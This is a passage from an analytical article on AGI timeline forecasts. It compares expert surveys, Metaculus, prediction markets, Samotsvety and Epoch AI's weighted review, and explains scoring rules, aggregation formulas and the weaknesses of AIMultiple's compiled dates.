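Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 wave's forecasts for 32 narrow tasks, using the answers of people who had named years. The test covered the first five and a half years of the forecasts. Levermore judged that 10 of the tasks had become feasible, while the experts' median answers implied about 9. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time would score 0.25. The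 experts would have scored about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

The experts got the overall pace about right but were less good at predicting which tasks AI would manage first. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 31% chance, the share that came true, would have matched the experts' score of 0.21, although nobody could have known that share in advance. Levermore found that AI had moved faster than expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. The experts' score depends on judgement calls. Rethink Priorities, where Levermore worked, notes that it was 0.19 until Levermore reconsidered two tasks.

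A forecast about mathematics has since missed by much more. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (each of which carries a million-dollar prize), within 27 years. They gave none of the other 38 tasks a later date. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, an internal OpenAI model has already solved the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids.

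A forecast with a 50% year of 2050 leaves some chance of an earlier date, so one early success does not refute it. But the task that respondents expected to come last was among the early ones. Their dates were also hard to reconcile, because they expected machines to beat people at every task by 2047 but to solve a problem of this kind only by 2050. HLMI may not be equally early, since it includes physical work, where Levermore found progress slower than expected.

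LEAP's experts did better on mathematics, though they had an easier question and two more years of evidence. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 of them in August and September 2025, and the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel may have been too cautious on software. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the best AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability, on METR's measure, by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model.

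Near-term results like these provide little evidence about who is right on AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 did about as well at predicting what AI would achieve in 2025 as people who expected it later.

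## What forecasting platforms and weighted reviews add

The answers to a survey don't change after it closes, so ESPAI's 2047 estimate still reflects what researchers thought in October 2023. A forecasting platform keeps its questions open for years and lets people revise their answers at any time. These platforms contribute a good deal to AIMultiple's early headline date, and most of its platform figures come from Metaculus.

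### How Metaculus arrives at a date

Anyone can open an account on Metaculus and make forecasts. For a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines the curves, giving recent forecasts more weight and normally leaving out bots. It displays the median date of the combined curve.

Metaculus has used a formula that weights recent forecasts much more heavily than older ones. It orders forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n, so with 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight. This keeps the predicted date current, but it also gives the 1,900 people in AIMultiple's count very unequal influence.

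AIMultiple takes its Metaculus dates from three questions. All three involve a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from people through conversation alone.

| Question | What the AI system must do | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakly general AI | Pass a fairly easy Turing test, do well on a set of language puzzles, match a good student on the mathematics SAT and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* | September 2027 (second half of 2026) |
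| Long, adversarial Turing test | Fool judges who are experts on AI, for at least two hours | May 2029 (October 2025) |
| General AI | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with images and audio, answer questions in many fields, write code and show general robotic skills | April 2030 (December 2026) |

The dates for weakly general AI and for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* are recent. The middle date comes from Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), which had only 175 forecasters. To pass that test, an AI must seem more human than at least 20% of the human participants to at least half the judges. The human participants know how AI systems tend to fail and try to prove that they are human.

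Such details make a large difference. *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) is a question about another Turing test, based on a public bet between Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. In October 2025, forecasters gave AI an 85% chance of passing that test before 2030. The same platform's 50% date for the long test was May 2029.

Fixed criteria are an advantage over surveys, whose respondents have to decide for themselves what "every task" includes. But criteria can become outdated. The question on weakly general AI, which Metaculus opened in 2020, refers to the Loebner Prize, a Turing test competition that has since ended. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* argues that this is the hardest of the four conditions, because it is the only one in which people try to make the AI fail. The date the question resolves now depends partly on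 whether somebody stages an equivalent test.

80,000 Hours points out that the general AI question is also too strict a test of AGI in one way and too loose in another. It requires robotic skills, which lag behind the rest of AI, so a system that could do any desk job might still fail. It doesn't require an AI to work independently for long periods or produce new scientific ideas, so a system might meet every condition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

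### A date that moves

In 2020 the Metaculus community put general AI about 50 years away. Its more recent forecasts have moved in both directions:

| Forecast made | 25% date | 50% date | 75% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | October 2026 | April 2030 | April 2038 |
| October 2025 | October 2028 | June 2033 | June 2045 |
| July–October 2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

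By early December 2026, Metaculus's 50% date was back at April 2030, where it had been in February 2025. AIMultiple's November edition lists 2033 for this question, a figure from August that was about three years later than the December forecast. Because these forecasts can move that much in a few months, a platform date is only useful with the day it was read.

Forecasts should change when the evidence does, so the movement isn't a fault in itself. But the apparent trend depends on which dates are compared. AGI seemed to be getting further away between February and October 2025, and has seemed to be getting closer since then.

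### What a market adds, and what AIMultiple's label loses

AIMultiple files Metaculus under "prediction markets", but Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the platform isn't one. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 costs 44 cents, the market implies a probability of about 44%. Traders who think the price is wrong can move it by betting heavily, but they lose money if they're mistaken.

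Metaculus users don't stake anything, so someone who knows a lot about a question can't bet more on it. *Metaculus and medians* quotes a critic's complaint that "some random person" therefore counts as much as an expert. The benefit is that no single rich or stubborn user can move the forecast very far. AIMultiple's label obscures this difference between a pooled opinion and a price.

Manifold is a prediction market whose traders use play money. AIMultiple takes its Manifold date from *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year an AI can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test. The expected year was 2032 in December 2025, 2046 in May 2026 and 2034 in August. On Metaculus, the date for weakly general AI moved by only eight months between October 2025 and June 2026, so Manifold's swing probably came from a few trades rather than news about AI. Manifold also has a copy of Metaculus's general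 AI question with the same criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. In April 2026 it had 23 traders and an expected year of 2036, about three years later than Metaculus's February forecast.

Kalshi and Polymarket use real money, but their main AGI questions are about announcements. *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a Kalshi market listed on the trading app Solflare, pays out if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI. In April 2026, the price implied a 26% chance of an announcement before 2028 and a 44% chance before 2030. OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and say nothing.

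The problem is worse when a market accepts an announcement from any company. In Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, traders give a 71% chance of an announcement before 2030. The rules exclude phrases such as "near-AGI" but accept a declaration from any public or private company, so a small startup with little reputation to lose could resolve the market with a press release.

Real-money markets can also attract little interest. By June 2026, Polymarket's question on whether OpenAI would announce AGI before 2027 had drawn 504 traders and $78,000 in trades, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. By comparison, The Information reported that bets on the release of a single OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in late 2025. It also described companies' efforts to stop employees from betting on confidential information, which is a particular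 concern when the company decides the outcome.

### What the track record covers

Metaculus's community forecast beat 99.5% of entrants in a large prediction contest in 2023 and 97.7% in 2024. Events given a 70% chance on Metaculus happen about 70% of the time.

Metaculus uses "proper" scoring rules, which give users a reason to be honest because they get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Its *Scores FAQ* starts with an example of a formula that isn't proper, in which the score is the probability given to the correct outcome. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, but can expect 0.8 by claiming to be certain.

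However, it may be a long time before anyone can score the AGI forecasts for accuracy, because both general AI questions can stay open until about 2200. The track record comes from resolved questions on other subjects, such as elections and epidemics. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* notes that forecasts have been less accurate on questions where they moved more, and the AGI forecast has moved a lot.

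The users are also self-selected, and 80,000 Hours suspects that those who answer AGI questions are unusually interested in AI. This might partly explain why Metaculus users expected general AI sooner than superforecasters did in 2022. A separate study that year asked 33 superforecasters about the same four conditions for general AI, and their median answer was a 25% chance by 2048. In October, Metaculus users gave a 29% chance by 2030, according to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Nobody can yet say which forecast was closer, although the superforecasters' predictions about the computing power used to train AI have already proved wrong.

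### Samotsvety's eight forecasts

Samotsvety's January 2023 forecast, which AIMultiple dates to 2026, came from people with an even better record and more knowledge of AI. Eight members estimated when an AI would pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge who could also consult experts. Samotsvety admitted that judges might still identify an AI long after it had become very capable and valuable, and asked its members to follow the definition "in spirit".

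The eight forecasts reached a 50% probability in years ranging from 2034 to 2060. The published figure of 2041 is their mean, which is later than the median of 2038 because two forecasts gave 2050 and 2060. Epoch AI fitted curves to the same forecasts, combined them differently and got 2043.

The 90% year that AIMultiple quotes, 2164, is less reliable because it is the mean of answers from six of the eight. The other two gave no such year, because they thought a catastrophe might prevent AGI from ever arriving and put the overall chance of AGI at 80% to 90%. As with Müller and Bostrom's survey, leaving out people who doubt that AGI will ever arrive makes the average date earlier.

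Samotsvety acknowledged that its record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months, and that members who find AI important may have been more likely to take part in the forecast. The group also thought the chance of AGI by 2030 depended heavily on whether China would blockade or invade Taiwan.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

The team made this forecast at the request of Epoch AI, which was preparing a literature review. In the 2023 review, Epoch AI compiled forecasts, as AIMultiple does in its article, but also explained its method. It separated forecasts based on explicit models from those based on people's overall judgement. Eight staff members then rated how much they trusted each forecast, and Epoch AI averaged their ratings to get the weights.

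| Forecast | Where it comes from | 50% year | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Models** | | **2089** | |
| Biological anchors | Ajeya Cotra's estimate of the computation needed and when it becomes affordable | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | Past AI research as a run of failed attempts | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Timing of past leaps in economic growth | After 2100 | 0.16 |
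| Whole brain emulation | When people could scan and simulate a brain | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Insights | Share of the necessary discoveries already made | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| **Judgements** | | **2045** | |
| Samotsvety | Eight forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 314 forecasters | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Ajeya Cotra | Personal forecast | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Personal forecast | 2060 | 0.12 |
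| ESPAI 2022 | 738 researchers | 2059 | 0.08 |

Epoch AI warned that the forecasts define their milestones differently, so readers should take the pooled dates "with an extra pinch of salt". Many forecasts also lacked some of the numbers Epoch AI needed, and it filled the gaps by fitting gamma curves, as ESPAI does, which can give odd results. For example, Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had put the chance at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch AI fitted its curve to the last two figures only, and the curve reached 10% in 2024. Epoch AI marked such values as interpolated and told readers not to expect this one to capture Karnofsky's views well.

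It pooled the two groups by different formulas. For the models, it took a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

For the judgements, it used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are o = p ÷ (1 − p), so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. With weights that add up to 1, the pooled odds are

o = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

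and the pooled probability is o ÷ (1 + o). Two pairs of forecasts with equal weights show the difference:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 10% | 5.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.1% and 10% | 5.05% | 1.0% |

A forecaster who says 0.1% instead of 1% is making a much stronger claim. This hardly changes the arithmetic mean, but it lowers the geometric mean by two-thirds. Epoch AI reasoned that a model's assumptions are either roughly right or not, so its weight can represent the chance that they are right, which leads to the arithmetic mean. People's overall judgements, by contrast, already take many arguments into account, so a very low number from one person should noticeably affect the average.

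Both methods average probabilities, whereas AIMultiple averages years. Averaging years would have given the insights model far too much influence. Its weight is only 0.03, but its median is after 3000, so it would have made the average at least 28 years later than if its median had been 2052.

Even so, the weights are opinions. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, and another 0.14. Applied to the published figures, the first person's weights imply about a 41% chance of transformative AI by 2050, and the second's about 16%. The pooled curve for the models is also flat, rising from 27% in 2050 to 54% in 2100, so a change of five percentage points moves the year it reaches 50% by about nine years. Epoch AI at least publishes the individual weights, so its readers can check how much they affect the result, which AIMultiple's readers cannot do.

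Weighting also can't make forecasts independent. Cotra has a forecast in both groups, and her personal one comes from the same model as the other, with updated inputs. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models. Epoch AI kept the groups apart, so each pooled date includes Cotra only once, but a reader who treats the two dates as separate evidence will count her work twice.

Weighting also doesn't bring old forecasts up to date. The Metaculus entry in Epoch AI's review dates from October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and its 50% year of 2039 is nine years later than Metaculus's current one. Epoch AI hoped to update the review, and its later work includes the comparison of forecasts for 2025 with what AI achieved that year.

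### Two compilations without a pooled date

80,000 Hours sorts its sources into company leaders, AI researchers, Metaculus users, superforecasters and Samotsvety, and compares the years by which each group gave AGI a 25% chance. These years range from 2026 for company leaders to 2047 for superforecasters. 80,000 Hours also lists each group's strengths and weaknesses. For example, company leaders see the next generation of AI first but have reasons to exaggerate. It concludes that expert opinion neither establishes nor rules out AGI before 2030.

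This format doesn't prevent mistakes. The table lists Samotsvety's definition as the same as Metaculus's, including robotic skills, but Samotsvety used only a Turing test. The table also has a Metaculus figure from January 2025, while the text above it has one from February 2026, but both are dated, so readers can see which is newer.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) instead follows the same forecasters over time. It charts forecasts from 13 named individuals, Metaculus and FutureSearch itself. Most of them moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. During 2025, several moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

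Following the same people avoids the effect that new names had on AIMultiple's list. To compare their forecasts, FutureSearch uses one approximate definition of AGI as AI that can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. It concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of the forecasts, and it certainly is for Metaculus, whose definition includes robotics.

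The forecasters in the chart are not independent either. FutureSearch chose people who publish precise forecasts and revise them. They are a small group who read each other's work and collaborate. One of them, Eli Lifland, also helped lead Samotsvety and worked on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. Lifland's current team, AI Futures, published a timelines update in November 2026, and Metaculus now lists that update among the "key factors" on its general AI question.
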